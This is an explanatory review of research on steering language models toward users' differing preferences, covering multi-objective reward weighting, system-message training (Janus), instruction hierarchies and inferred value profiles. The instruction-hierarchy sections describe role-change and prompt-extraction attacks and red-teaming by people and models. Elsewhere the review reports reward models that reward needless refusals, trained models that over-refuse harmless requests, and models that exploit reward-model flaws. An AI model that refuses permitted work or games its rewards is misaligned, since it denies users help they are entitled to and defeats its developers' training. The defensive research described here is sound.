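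Reward models produced all these scores, and some of the sample answers show that a good score can mean little. One user asked how to get close to a crocodile without it snapping. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model suggested approaching slowly, distracting the animal with food or scaring it with a pole. With equal preference weights, it recommended enchantments and leather armour, and with all the weight on humour, it recommended a really big hat. He and colleagues consider these answers well matched to the requested preferences. The hat is at least funny, but the equal-weight answer is closer to nonsense than to a compromise between a joke and useful advice.

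Lee and colleagues found that the harmlessness reward model they had used in training rewarded refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yoghurt. A different reward model penalised the same refusals. The study by He and colleagues seems to have used the same harmlessness reward model as Lee and colleagues, on the same collection of requests, so part of its harmlessness range may consist of needless refusals.

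### What a weighted sum cannot reach

He et al. motivate their penalty with a simulated fisherman who spends each of 200 steps either fishing or gathering wood. Each attempt has an even chance of success, so he ends up with about 100 items however he divides his time. If the preference weights are 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for fish, gathering only wood earns a weighted reward of 60, whereas 60 pieces of wood and 40 fish earn $0.6\times60+0.4\times40=52$. The weighted sum is therefore highest when he gathers only wood, and with any fish weight above 0.5 it would be highest when he only fishes. In the experiment, policies trained on weighted sums tended toward one product, while the single model trained with the penalty stayed close to the requested proportions.

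With discrete answers, a weighted sum can miss a compromise entirely. Suppose that three answers are possible, with these scores on self-direction and tradition:

| Answer | Self-direction | Tradition | Total at preference weights $(w,\,1-w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 1 | 0 | $w$ |
| Take over the shop | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ |
| Try a year in the shop | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Each extreme answer scores 0 where the trial year scores 0.45, so neither dominates the trial year, and it is on the Pareto front. But the better extreme answer's weighted total is the larger of $w$ and $1-w$, which is always at least 0.5, so no choice of preference weights gives the trial year the highest total.

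The standard reply is that a model choosing at random between the two extreme answers averages 0.5 on each value, which is better than 0.45 on each. Lee and colleagues note more generally that a weighted sum finds every point on the front if the available policies include all such random mixtures and the supporting preference weights are positive. The average is a reasonable measure for a company that serves a million requests. But the shopkeeper's daughter asks once and gets an extreme answer either way, and she may get the opposite answer if she asks again the next day, so the average is much less useful to her.

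In practice, the penalty for moving away from the starting model stops the trained model from dropping the trial year entirely. With equal preference weights, $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that gives all three answers equal probability, the optimal policy gives the trial year about 23 per cent of the time and each extreme about 38 per cent. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 reduces the trial year's share to 0.3 per cent.

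The matching penalty from He and colleagues solves less than the fisherman example suggests, because a fisherman can divide his time within one episode, whereas each answer can make only one recommendation. Their constraint, as they state it, applies to the average reward over many answers. At equal preference weights, the random mixture averages (0.5, 0.5) and satisfies the constraint exactly, so it does slightly better than the trial year. To favour the trial year, the penalty would have to apply to each answer separately. The same is true of the method in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), which maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. Requiring at least 0.4 on tradition would rule out taking the job and select the trial year, but only if the threshold applied to every answer.

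### Training on the preference weights that a model serves worst

The performance of a preference-conditioned policy also depends on which preference weights it is trained on. Lee and colleagues tested this by varying how often each combination of weights was used in training. When most combinations were close to equal, the model produced a good Pareto front for harmlessness and helpfulness, but its front for humour and helpfulness collapsed. Training mostly on weights that strongly favoured one objective restored the second front. A developer can't easily know in advance which choice will work.

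Training for the best average can also make the model worse for a minority of users. Suppose a change to the model raises the weighted reward by 0.1 for 90 per cent of the sampled preference weights and lowers it by 0.1 for the other 10 per cent. The average rises by 0.08, so training pushes the model toward this change, even if the 10 per cent were already the worst served.

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed MAESTRO, which chooses the preference weights adversarially. It trains the model's parameters $\theta$ for

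$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\text{weighted reward of }\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)\big].$$

Here $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to one, and $\alpha$ controls whether the draws cluster near the middle, near the extremes or toward one objective. In each round, the algorithm first collects a few answers under different preference weights and shifts $\alpha$ toward the weights with low weighted rewards. It then trains the model on a larger batch drawn from the new distribution. To keep a reward model with large scores from dominating the first step, the algorithm compares each answer's score with the others in its batch instead of using the raw score. The prompt gives the preference weights in plain English, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and briefly describes each objective.

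On BeaverTails, a collection of mostly harmful requests, MAESTRO's lowest weighted reward across preference settings for harmlessness and helpfulness was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups, the best of the other methods. For humour and helpfulness, the figures were 1.08 and 0.67. On summaries, Bone Soups had a better worst case than MAESTRO. Lee and colleagues explain that the two reward models barely conflict there, which leaves little trade-off to learn.

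Searching for low rewards can turn up settings where the reward is low for reasons that training can't fix. In the three-answer example, a perfect policy earns 1 at either extreme but only 0.5 at equal preference weights, so the adversary would keep choosing equal weights even though the model had nothing left to learn there. Measuring how far the model falls short of the best attainable reward would avoid this, but that reward is usually unknown. MAESTRO also keeps the weighted sum, so it doesn't make the trial year any easier to reach.

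Lee and colleagues' model trains on the weighted sum with no matching penalty and still produces wide fronts, which is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' ablation. The descriptions of the objectives may explain some of the difference, because removing them narrowed MAESTRO's fronts at the extremes. The adversary may also explain some of it. Lee and colleagues did not compare their model with He and colleagues', so it remains unclear whether the penalty is worth having once a developer chooses the prompts and preference weights well.

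### People who don't think in decimals

An obvious objection is that hardly anyone knows their preference weights. The shopkeeper's daughter might say that she cares about her family but doesn't want to spend her life selling hinges. She is unlikely to say 0.6 and 0.4, and even less likely to know how the answer would differ at 0.5. He and colleagues reply that the numbers can sit behind a friendlier interface, with a small module that translates ordinary language into weights, but they did not build this module. The translation would also lose precision, since "mostly tradition" could reasonably mean anything from 0.6 to 0.9.

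Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, remove the user's choice altogether unless she wants to make it. They train a small network, the adapter, to predict suitable preference weights from the request. Its training data are ordinary comparisons in which raters preferred one answer to another. The researchers assume that the preferred answer strikes a good balance for that request, so they score it on every objective and convert its scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ into preference weights:

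$$w_k=\frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the highest score dominates. With $\tau=1$, scores of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness become preference weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The adapter can choose the preference weights during training, in place of random draws, and supply defaults when the user states none.

In one test, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model on four objectives, including honesty and truthfulness. With GPT-4o as the judge, using the adapter's preference weights instead of equal ones raised the win rate from 41.4 to 47.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, and from 44.2 to 63.5 per cent on the harder Arena-Hard benchmark.

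These are large gains in general quality, but they don't show that the adapter inferred anyone's priorities. The formula uses only the preferred answer's scores. If nearly every answer to a request would be helpful, helpfulness gets a high preference weight even when it had nothing to do with the raters' choice. More importantly, the adapter receives the request but no information about who wrote it, so two people who ask the same question get the same preference weights, based on what raters liked. Liu and colleagues use a sensitive political question as an example of when users struggle to choose a balance, and the adapter would give everyone who asked it the same one. The adapter is therefore a more flexible way of setting default values.

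### Objectives chosen in advance

Preference weights cover only objectives that already have a reward model, so adding respect for family customs to He et al.'s model would require another reward model and retraining.

Lee and colleagues found that a trained model can transfer some of its skill to a new objective. They took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the prompt to describe humour and helpfulness, and varied the percentages. They also tested the reverse. The transferred models covered most of a front, and their scores spanned a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's with the same prompts. This suggests that the models learned something general about following stated percentages. However, both pairs included helpfulness, so each test introduced only one new objective.

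A more flexible reply is to leave the model as it is and describe the objectives in words. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, do this with adjustable preference weights and no separate reward models. At each token, the method runs the model with each objective's description in the prompt and compares the results with the model's ordinary predictions. A token that becomes more likely with the description gets a positive score for that objective. The method keeps a running total $\hat R_k$ for each objective and recalculates the preference weights as

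$$w_k^{*}=\frac{w_k\,e^{-\hat R_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\hat R_j/\tau}}.$$

The formula lowers the weight of an objective that has scored well so far and raises the weight of a neglected one. It comes from penalizing departures from the user's original weights $w$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of that penalty. If the user chose weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the running totals are 2 and 1, a $\tau$ of 5 gives 0.66 and 0.34. A $\tau$ of 1, which Luo and colleagues use, gives 0.46 and 0.54, so the user's second priority now outweighs her first. The formula favours equal running totals, which can drift further apart as an answer gets longer. A user who deliberately chose unequal weights may not want this correction.

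The main experiment did not test that situation. It used 945 requests, each with four written preferences of equal importance, and GPT-4o graded the answers on each preference from 1 to 5. With Llama 3.1 8B, putting the preferences in the prompt produced an average grade of 3.97, and the full method raised it to 4.08. The lowest of the four grades, averaged over the requests, rose from 2.96 to 3.22. Much of this gain may come from parts of the method other than the adjustment of preference weights. When Luo and colleagues removed that adjustment from a much smaller model, the average grade fell from 2.99 to 2.88 and the lowest from 1.87 to 1.80.

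In a separate test that varied the preference weights for humour and helpfulness, the method spread its answers along the front better than prompts alone did. Models trained on the two rewards moved more smoothly as the weights changed, but they generally scored lower, and Luo and colleagues found that they were more prone to exploit flaws in the reward models. The method avoids training but generates text more slowly, taking 0.16 seconds per token compared with 0.05 for Rewards-in-Context. Running the objectives in parallel reduced this to 0.12 to 0.15 seconds.

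## Janus: training a model on thousands of written system messages

MATO describes objectives in words and leaves the model unchanged, so it depends on how well the model already responds to such descriptions. Training can improve that response. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) created Janus by fine-tuning a small open model on about 197,000 system messages (system prompts), each describing a different set of preferences. They are a different team from Lee, Cho and Park, who built MAESTRO.

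"Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization" reports that in early experiments open models, unlike commercial ones, adapted poorly to preferences in the system message. It suggests this may be because developers usually train open models with one generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant". A message that never changes can't help the model predict which answer is right, so training doesn't teach the model to use it.

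### From 107 values to 197,000 system messages

The dataset, called the Multifaceted Collection, began as 1.27 million instructions from five existing collections. Lee and colleagues cut these to 65,653 by removing duplicates, sampling, and dropping instructions that already gave the model a role to play. They then wrote a hierarchy of preferences by hand, with four dimensions, 18 subdimensions and 107 values.

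| Dimension | Subdimensions | Some of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Formality, clarity, conciseness, vividness, format, tone | Informal, step-by-step, sympathetic |
| Background knowledge | Basic, novice, intermediate, advanced, expert | Minimum awareness of the topic, five or more years in the field |
| Informativeness | Depth, creativity, efficiency, practicality | Nuanced insights, tailored examples |
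| Harmlessness | Accuracy, morality, trustworthiness | No severe errors, culturally inclusive, admits mistakes |

For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, read a sample from the hierarchy and wrote a new set of four preferences, one per dimension. It did this three times per instruction, turned each set into a paragraph that assigns the model a role, and wrote an answer to fit each paragraph. This expanded the hierarchy to 6,027 subdimensions and almost 800,000 values.

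One instruction is to write a Python function that takes two strings and returns a boolean indicating which is longer. GPT-4 Turbo generated four preferences for the answer: code over explanation, a reader who knows basic programming, several variations on the solution, and ethical coding. It then used these to write a system message describing a Python mentor who presents "multiple ways to tackle a problem". The matching answer gives a one-line comparison, then a longer version that reports the result in words.

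Few of these preferences are values in Schwartz's sense. Most concern how an answer is written and for whom, and the closest to self-direction is probably "adventurousness", which the hierarchy lists under tone. More than a fifth of the instructions come from a single collection of coding questions. Every system message also includes a harmlessness preference, so the model never has to choose between harmlessness and something else the user cares about. Janus is therefore mainly evidence about steering style, detail and level of expertise. It leaves open whether the same training would help a model follow a profile that favours tradition over self-direction.

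### One question under two system messages

One test question describes two events, sunlight filling a room and curtains being opened, and asks which caused the other. When the system message describes a mentor skilled in clear, logical thought, Janus writes that closed curtains block light, so opening them let the sunlight in. When the message describes a physics tutor, it gives the same answer after several paragraphs on photons, the atmosphere and curtain materials.

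GPT-4 answered in a few sentences under either message and mentioned photons only under the second. Lee and colleagues conclude that Janus switches between kinds of expertise more easily. The switch is more visible, but some of the added physics is muddled. For example, Janus wrote that opening the curtains allows them "to hang freely", which would leave the window covered.

The physics message also gives away the answer by using opened curtains and a sunlit room as an example of cause and effect. GPT-4 Turbo's prompt included the question when it wrote the preferences. A real user would usually write her profile before asking her questions, and many of the questions would be unrelated to it. Lee and colleagues point out that the Python mentor's message would suit most coding questions, but they did not test one fixed profile across many unrelated requests.

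They had tried to prevent such hints with the hierarchy. When GPT-4 Turbo invented preferences without it, some included instructions for solving the problem, and one was for nutritional benefits in a maths problem about apples. However, they compared only ten samples, and the curtains example shows that the hierarchy did not stop all the hints.

### Janus and its variants

All versions start from Mistral 7B v0.2, an open model with seven billion parameters. Janus 7B learns to imitate all 197,000 answers by supervised fine-tuning. Janus+DPO first imitates a third of them, with one system message per instruction, and then learns from pairs of answers by direct preference optimisation. The preferred answer in each pair was written for the system message in the prompt, and the rejected answer for a different message paired with the same instruction. Both may be good answers, so the model has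 to use the system message to tell which is better. Janus+ORPO uses a related algorithm that combines imitation and comparison in one stage.

Lee and colleagues also trained a single reward model on such pairs. They had to continue its training on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, because otherwise it rewarded answers that merely paraphrased the system message. When this reward model chose the best of 64 answers from Janus+DPO, the average score on their main benchmark rose from 4.24 to 4.31 out of 5.

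That benchmark, Multifaceted Bench, has 921 cases built from 315 instructions in five existing tests. Each case has a new system message, a reference answer and four scoring rubrics, one for each dimension. Korean undergraduates compared Janus with three other models on one case per instruction. They preferred Janus's answer, or considered both answers good, in 75.2 per cent of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, 72.4 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4 per cent with GPT-4. Counting ties as successes makes Janus's lead look larger, since the same ties would also count for the other models. The paper's introduction gives 74.8, 70.8 and 57.9 per cent and calls them win rates, so the size of the lead over GPT-4 is especially uncertain.

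GPT-4 Turbo then scored a wider range of models on all 921 cases, from 1 to 5.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.91 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.93 |
| GPT-4 | 4.10 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 4.10 |
| Janus 7B | 4.17 |
| Janus+ORPO 7B | 4.18 |
| Janus+DPO 7B | 4.24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.35 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 4.39 |

Janus also did better than Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct on general requests without a profile. On AlpacaEval 2, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, was 26.9 per cent, compared with 22.9 per cent for Llama and 17.1 per cent for Mistral. These results date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced every model in the table.

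### How much the system messages add

A higher score could just mean that Janus learned to write better answers. Lee and colleagues tested this by training versions with and without the varied messages and the answers written for them.

| System messages in training | Answers in training | Multifaceted Bench (1 to 5) | MT-Bench, general requests (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
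| Generic | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Written for varied preferences | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Varied | Written for varied preferences | 4.17 | 7.74 |

The full method gains 0.29 points on Multifaceted Bench over training on generally helpful answers alone. Training on the new answers without the system messages that prompted them accounts for 0.13 of this gain. Including the messages adds the other 0.16, which is the clearest evidence that the model learns something from them. Adding more messages per instruction helps much less, raising the average score from 4.14 with one message to 4.17 with three.

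In another ablation, Janus's scores fell only slightly when the system message was removed at test time, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But the rubrics grade how well an answer fits preferences that the model was not given in this condition. For its scores to stay nearly as high, either the preferences must be easy to guess from the question or much of the score must reflect general quality. The scores of Mistral 7B Instruct dropped substantially in the same test, so the messages do contain information that some models need, but the benchmark is a poor measure of Janus's steerability.

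A more direct check is to compare a model's answers to the same question under different system messages. Lee and colleagues did this with three messages per question, measuring the overlap in wording between answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.23 for Janus, 0.26 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo. Janus varied its wording the most, but the measure does not show whether the changes followed the instructions in the messages.

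### The same model as author and judge

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferences, system messages and answers used to train Janus. It also wrote the test messages, reference answers and rubrics, and graded the results. A high score therefore shows that Janus's answers fit GPT-4 Turbo's interpretation of each message. If GPT-4 Turbo's training answers treat a request for empathy as a request for long, gentle replies, Janus learns to write such replies and scores well for them. Janus's answers were longer on average than GPT-4 Turbo's, and close in length to the reference answers.

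There is some evidence that the judge did not simply reward its own style. It gave Llama 3 Instruct 70B a higher average than GPT-4 Turbo, and the students also preferred Janus to the three models they compared it with. But the students saw GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers and rubrics while judging, so their verdicts were not independent of that model's output. Human annotators who checked the test material rated 70 per cent of the reference answers good and 6.3 per cent poor, while the other 23.7 per cent followed the user's instruction but not the system message. They also found 22.8 per cent of the rubrics inadequate. Lee and colleagues removed only 24 of the original 945 cases, so many of these flawed answers and rubrics must have stayed in the benchmark.

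The more basic problem is that the preferences in the system messages didn't belong to real people. A convincing test would ask people to write their own system messages and then judge the answers without first seeing a reference answer. Inferring a profile from one person's ratings at least starts from real preferences.

Among later papers, *MOSLIM* (2025) discusses Janus as a way to control many preferences with one model, and *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) includes Janus 7B in its tests. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) works in the opposite direction, writing system prompts from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One of its prompt formats, called JANUS, assigns a role in flowing prose, much as Lee and colleagues' messages do.

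### The instruction hierarchy

Janus's training assumes that the user's requests are compatible with the system message. A company that sells an assistant also has to plan for users whose requests conflict with the system message, and for web pages that contain instructions. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models were easy to manipulate because they often gave text from all these sources the same authority. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, compare this to a computer that runs every program with full access to the system.

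They proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then the output of tools such as web search. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with those above it. For example, a bot that a developer has set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but it should keep selling cars if the customer tells it that it is now a gardening helper.

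To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put the parts at different levels of the ranking. They then trained the model to answer the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not sensibly continue.

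GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on these examples resisted attacks better than a version trained without them, by up to 63 per cent in the main tests and up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack left out of training. Describing the ranking in the system message, without the extra training, worked much less well. But the trained model refused more harmless requests in two tests whose questions resembled attacks.

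### IH-Challenge and the limits of a ranking

OpenAI has since added a level for developers between its own system messages and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a procedure for narrowing down the acceptable answers. Start with the set $\mathcal{B}_0$ of all possible answers, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the answers allowed by the $i$-th source, counting from the top. Then

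$$\mathcal{B}_i=\begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_{i-1}\cap\mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some answer satisfies both,}\\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for a definition of it. The model should satisfy both by explaining "picture elements" without using the banned word. If the user insists that the answer contain the word, the model can't satisfy both and should follow the system message.

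A value profile fits this scheme less well. "Give most weight to the family's customs" makes some answers better than others, but it doesn't divide them into allowed and forbidden. If the shopkeeper's daughter has decided to leave and wants help planning the move, it is unclear whether helping her breaks the rule. With a ranking, a developer can forbid the model to recommend selling the shop, but can't specify how strongly tradition should count against the user's wishes.

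Each training task in IH-Challenge sets a rule that a short program can check, such as writing valid JSON (a structured data format) or including the word "kiwi". The task has a high-ranking instruction, a checking program and an empty space for a lower-ranked message. A second model fills the space with an attack, tries it on the model being trained, and revises the attack when it fails. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model being trained for following the high-ranking instruction.

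Some tasks reward the model for answering a harmless request that only looks forbidden, such as when the system message gives a password and says that it isn't confidential. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model's average score on such requests fell from 95 to 83 per cent.

| Test of GPT-5 Mini | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of the ranking | 84.1% | 94.1% |
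| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Tasks on which human attackers failed | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

The human attackers were 127 remote workers who could keep revising their attempts and usually competed for a bounty of $510. They made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model and succeeded on 11.7 per cent of the tasks. Guo and colleagues also trained another model to attack it, and that model's success rate rose steadily during training.

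The training tasks include nothing like a value profile, because no short program can check whether an answer gave tradition enough weight. The training did carry over to one kind of written policy that requires judgement. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, with little loss of helpfulness. The transfer could be weaker for a profile that favours tradition, which may conflict with a model's default values, whereas safety policies mostly reinforce caution that post-training has already taught.

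Other researchers are less confident that the ranking holds. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the ranking as brittle in recent evaluations of commercial models and notes that a model can give too much internal weight to the user's request. *Control Illusion* (2025) is subtitled *The Failure of Instruction Hierarchies in Large Language Models*. Conflicting instructions can also reach a model through pictures, and *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) extends both training and testing to these cases.

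The number of levels is another limit. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five fixed levels in training, and it is unclear whether they can handle more. A family-business adviser might easily need five or more if a software company, a bank, a branch manager and several relatives can all give it instructions.

Where the user states her profile also matters. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks earlier conversation below the current user message, so a passing remark could override a preference she gave ten messages ago. Putting the preference in the system prompt protects it better, although a persona can also fade over a long conversation without any conflicting instruction.

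### What OpenAI and Anthropic let people change

A company also has to decide what each level may change. OpenAI publishes its intended rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither developers nor users can override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm, breaking the law and undermining the ranking itself. Much of the rest are defaults. Within the safety limits, developers and users can change tone, depth, format and even point of view. If a user asks the model to insult her for fun, for example, it should generally do so, despite a default against abuse.

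Some defaults are easier to change than others. The model may adjust its tone or style to suit the context without being told to, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on explicit instruction. OpenAI wants any such shift to be visible to the user. A request for advice from a traditional point of view fits these rules easily, but a persona is harder to classify. "Answer as a third-generation shopkeeper" implies a point of view without explicitly asking for biased facts, so the model should presumably adopt the shopkeeper's outlook and still get the facts right.

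These rules leave developers with a good deal of power. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise does not cover products other companies build with its models, and those companies' instructions rank above the user's. The user may also have trouble finding out what those instructions say. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to refuse explicit requests for its system message, though it could still answer basic questions about the message, such as whether the model had a browser. The same training can make a value profile harder both to override and to discover.

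Anthropic distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. It gives Claude heuristics for weighing helpfulness to each against other values. Its more specific guidelines, on matters such as medical advice, take priority over general helpfulness but should never conflict with *Claude's Constitution*, the published description of Claude's intended character and conduct. *Claude's Constitution* concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match these ideals. OpenAI likewise describes its Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its current models.

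Claude can take on a persona with a different identity, but *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a rule that it must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI persona. The model could therefore play the third-generation shopkeeper until the daughter sincerely asked whether she was talking to a person.

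## Written value profiles inferred from one person's judgements

GPT-4 Turbo generated the preferences used to train Janus. A system prompt helps most when users can put their values into words. Many people can't, but their past judgements may contain evidence of those values. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used one language model to turn a person's judgements into a written profile, and a second to predict the same person's new judgements from the profile alone.

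### From two survey answers to a prediction

*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025), a dissertation that includes this work, gives an example based on a British opinion survey. A participant answers "strong yes" to banning cars in city centres and "yes" to whether high immigration is good for the country. The first model, called the encoder, reads answers like these and lists values or beliefs that the person may hold. It may speculate, and it is instructed to give general beliefs that would apply to other questions. In this example, the profile begins with compassion and empathy, then social justice and equality.

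The second model, the decoder, receives the profile and a new question, whether the participant favours universal basic income, but not the participant's original answers. It outputs a probability for each possible reply. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it gives "strong yes" a probability of 0.20 without the profile and 0.40 with it. If the participant answers "strong yes", the profile has doubled the probability the decoder assigns to the correct reply.

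The inferred profile is still a guess. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same answers and that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. For example, someone could want cars banned because she cycles to work, and favour immigration because her firm can't find staff.

For the main results, the researchers prompted Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as the encoder and fine-tuned only the decoder, Gemma 2 9B. They trained the decoder using half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They left the encoder untrained partly to keep the profiles readable. Training both models together might have produced profiles with wording that helped the decoder but misled a human reader.

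### Measuring what the profile keeps

The researchers score each prediction by its loss, $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the decoder gave to the person's actual answer. Let $H(Y\mid X)$ be the average loss when the decoder sees only the question $X$, and $H(Y\mid X,P)$ the average loss when it also sees the profile $P$. The usable information in the profile is the difference:

$$I(P\to Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,P).$$

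In the invented example, the loss falls from $-\ln 0.20=1.61$ to $-\ln 0.40=0.92$, so the profile provides 0.69 nats of information (nats are the unit used with natural logarithms). The same calculation works for any other description of a person, with a separate decoder trained for each kind of description. Dividing the information in the profile by the information in the raw judgements $E$ gives the share that the profile preserves, $I(P\to Y\mid X)/I(E\to Y\mid X)$.

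On OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, the decoder's average loss was 0.987 nats when it received only the question. The loss fell to 0.829 when the decoder also received up to 32 of the person's other answers, and to 0.870 when it received the profile instead. The profile therefore kept 74 per cent of the reduction achieved with the answers (0.117 of 0.158 nats).

| Dataset | Judgements | Raters | Information in raw judgements | In the profile | In all demographics | Share preserved |
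|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | American survey questions | 10,000 | 0.158 | 0.117 | 0.128 | 74% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Toxic comments | 864 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.003 | 76% |
| DICES | Toxic conversations | 160 | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.002 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | Moral judgements | 4,500 | 0.305 | 0.286 | None available | 94% |
| Habermas | British policy questions | 259 | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 52% |
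| PRISM | Choices between chatbot answers | 1,400 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 220% |

The claim that profiles keep more than 70 per cent of the information is based on the first four datasets. The other two have fewer than 10,000 ratings each, and PRISM's 220 per cent is a ratio of two small, noisy numbers.

ValuePrism's 94 per cent also needs a caveat, because each "rater" is a value, right or duty rather than a person, and GPT-4 generated the dataset. Working out that a set of judgements came from, say, a concern for honesty is probably easier than working out what a particular person cares about. For people, the range is 71 to 76 per cent.

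Even that range may slightly overstate how well the profiles did. The encoder could use all the judgements set aside for writing the profile, while the decoder that worked from raw judgements was given at most 32, or 16 on DICES. A typical DICES rater had judged about 400 conversations, so some profiles were probably based on evidence that the comparison decoder never received.

Readers can also easily mistake the 70 per cent figure for a measure of how much of the person the profile captures. On OpinionQA, the profile removed about 12 per cent of the decoder's total loss and raised its accuracy from 52.0 to 60.3 per cent. Giving the decoder eight raw answers worked just as well, so a developer who only wants accurate predictions can put those in the prompt instead. The practical reason to use a profile is that people can read it and perhaps correct it. The encoder also has to be good enough.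 On DICES, predictions were worse with profiles written by the small Gemma model than with no profile.

### Demographics and shared profiles

OpinionQA was the only dataset where demographic descriptions were more informative than profiles, mostly because of politics. Ideology alone provided 0.091 nats of information. The decoder did best when given both demographics and a profile, which together provided 0.158 nats, as much as 32 raw answers. Demographics added little in the other datasets. VALUEFLOW's use of OpinionQA to describe whole demographic groups is therefore somewhat justified for political surveys, but the same approach would reveal very little about who finds a conversation toxic.

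Sorensen and colleagues also tried replacing individual profiles with a few shared ones. They drew 100 profiles at random and calculated how well each predicted every rater's known judgements. Sorensen illustrates this with a rater who said yes to two questions and no to a third. Under one candidate profile, the decoder gave those answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, for a total loss of

$$-\ln 0.9-\ln 0.7-\ln 0.3=1.67.$$

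Another candidate's loss was 3.04, so the first fits this rater better. The algorithm searches for the two, four or eight profiles that give the lowest total loss when each rater is assigned to the profile that fits them best. Unlike most earlier methods of grouping raters, it doesn't require them to have judged the same items.

On DICES, two shared profiles preserved 60 per cent of the information and eight preserved 93 per cent. On OpinionQA, eight preserved 77 per cent. Both eight-profile figures are higher than those for individual profiles. A likely reason is that the method picks the shared profile that best predicts the rater's known answers, whereas the encoder writes an individual profile once, without testing it against those answers. Choosing the best of several drafts might improve individual profiles too. Eight shared profiles preserved much less on Hatespeech-Kumar (46 per cent)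 and ValuePrism (23 per cent), where the differences between raters may be harder to sort into a few types.

With two clusters on OpinionQA, one contained almost only conservatives and the other mostly liberals, although the algorithm had no demographic data. On DICES, the clusters cut across demographic groups. The two-cluster solution divided raters mainly by tolerance for offensive language, but both shared profiles also described the rater as caring more about intent than impact. A statement in a profile can therefore seem informative without explaining why the raters it describes differ from others.

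### Do predictions follow the words?

If a user edits her profile, the predictions should change accordingly. Sorensen and colleagues tested something close to this by running the decoder on each question with 100 different profiles and picking the two whose predictions differed most. They then asked Gemini to match each of the two profiles to its predictions.

One question was whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral. With a profile that stressed individual liberty and autonomy, the decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92 per cent. With a profile that put the collective good above individual needs, it gave "immoral" a probability of 94 per cent. Gemini's accuracy in matching such pairs ranged from 80 per cent on PRISM to 96 per cent on Hatespeech-Kumar, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

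The decoder responds to what the profiles mean. But nobody edited a profile in this test, and choosing the most different pair made the matching easier. A user is more likely to make a small change, such as replacing "strong belief in individual liberty" with "some belief in individual liberty". It is not yet known whether the predictions would then change by a sensible amount.

### Predicting a person and answering her

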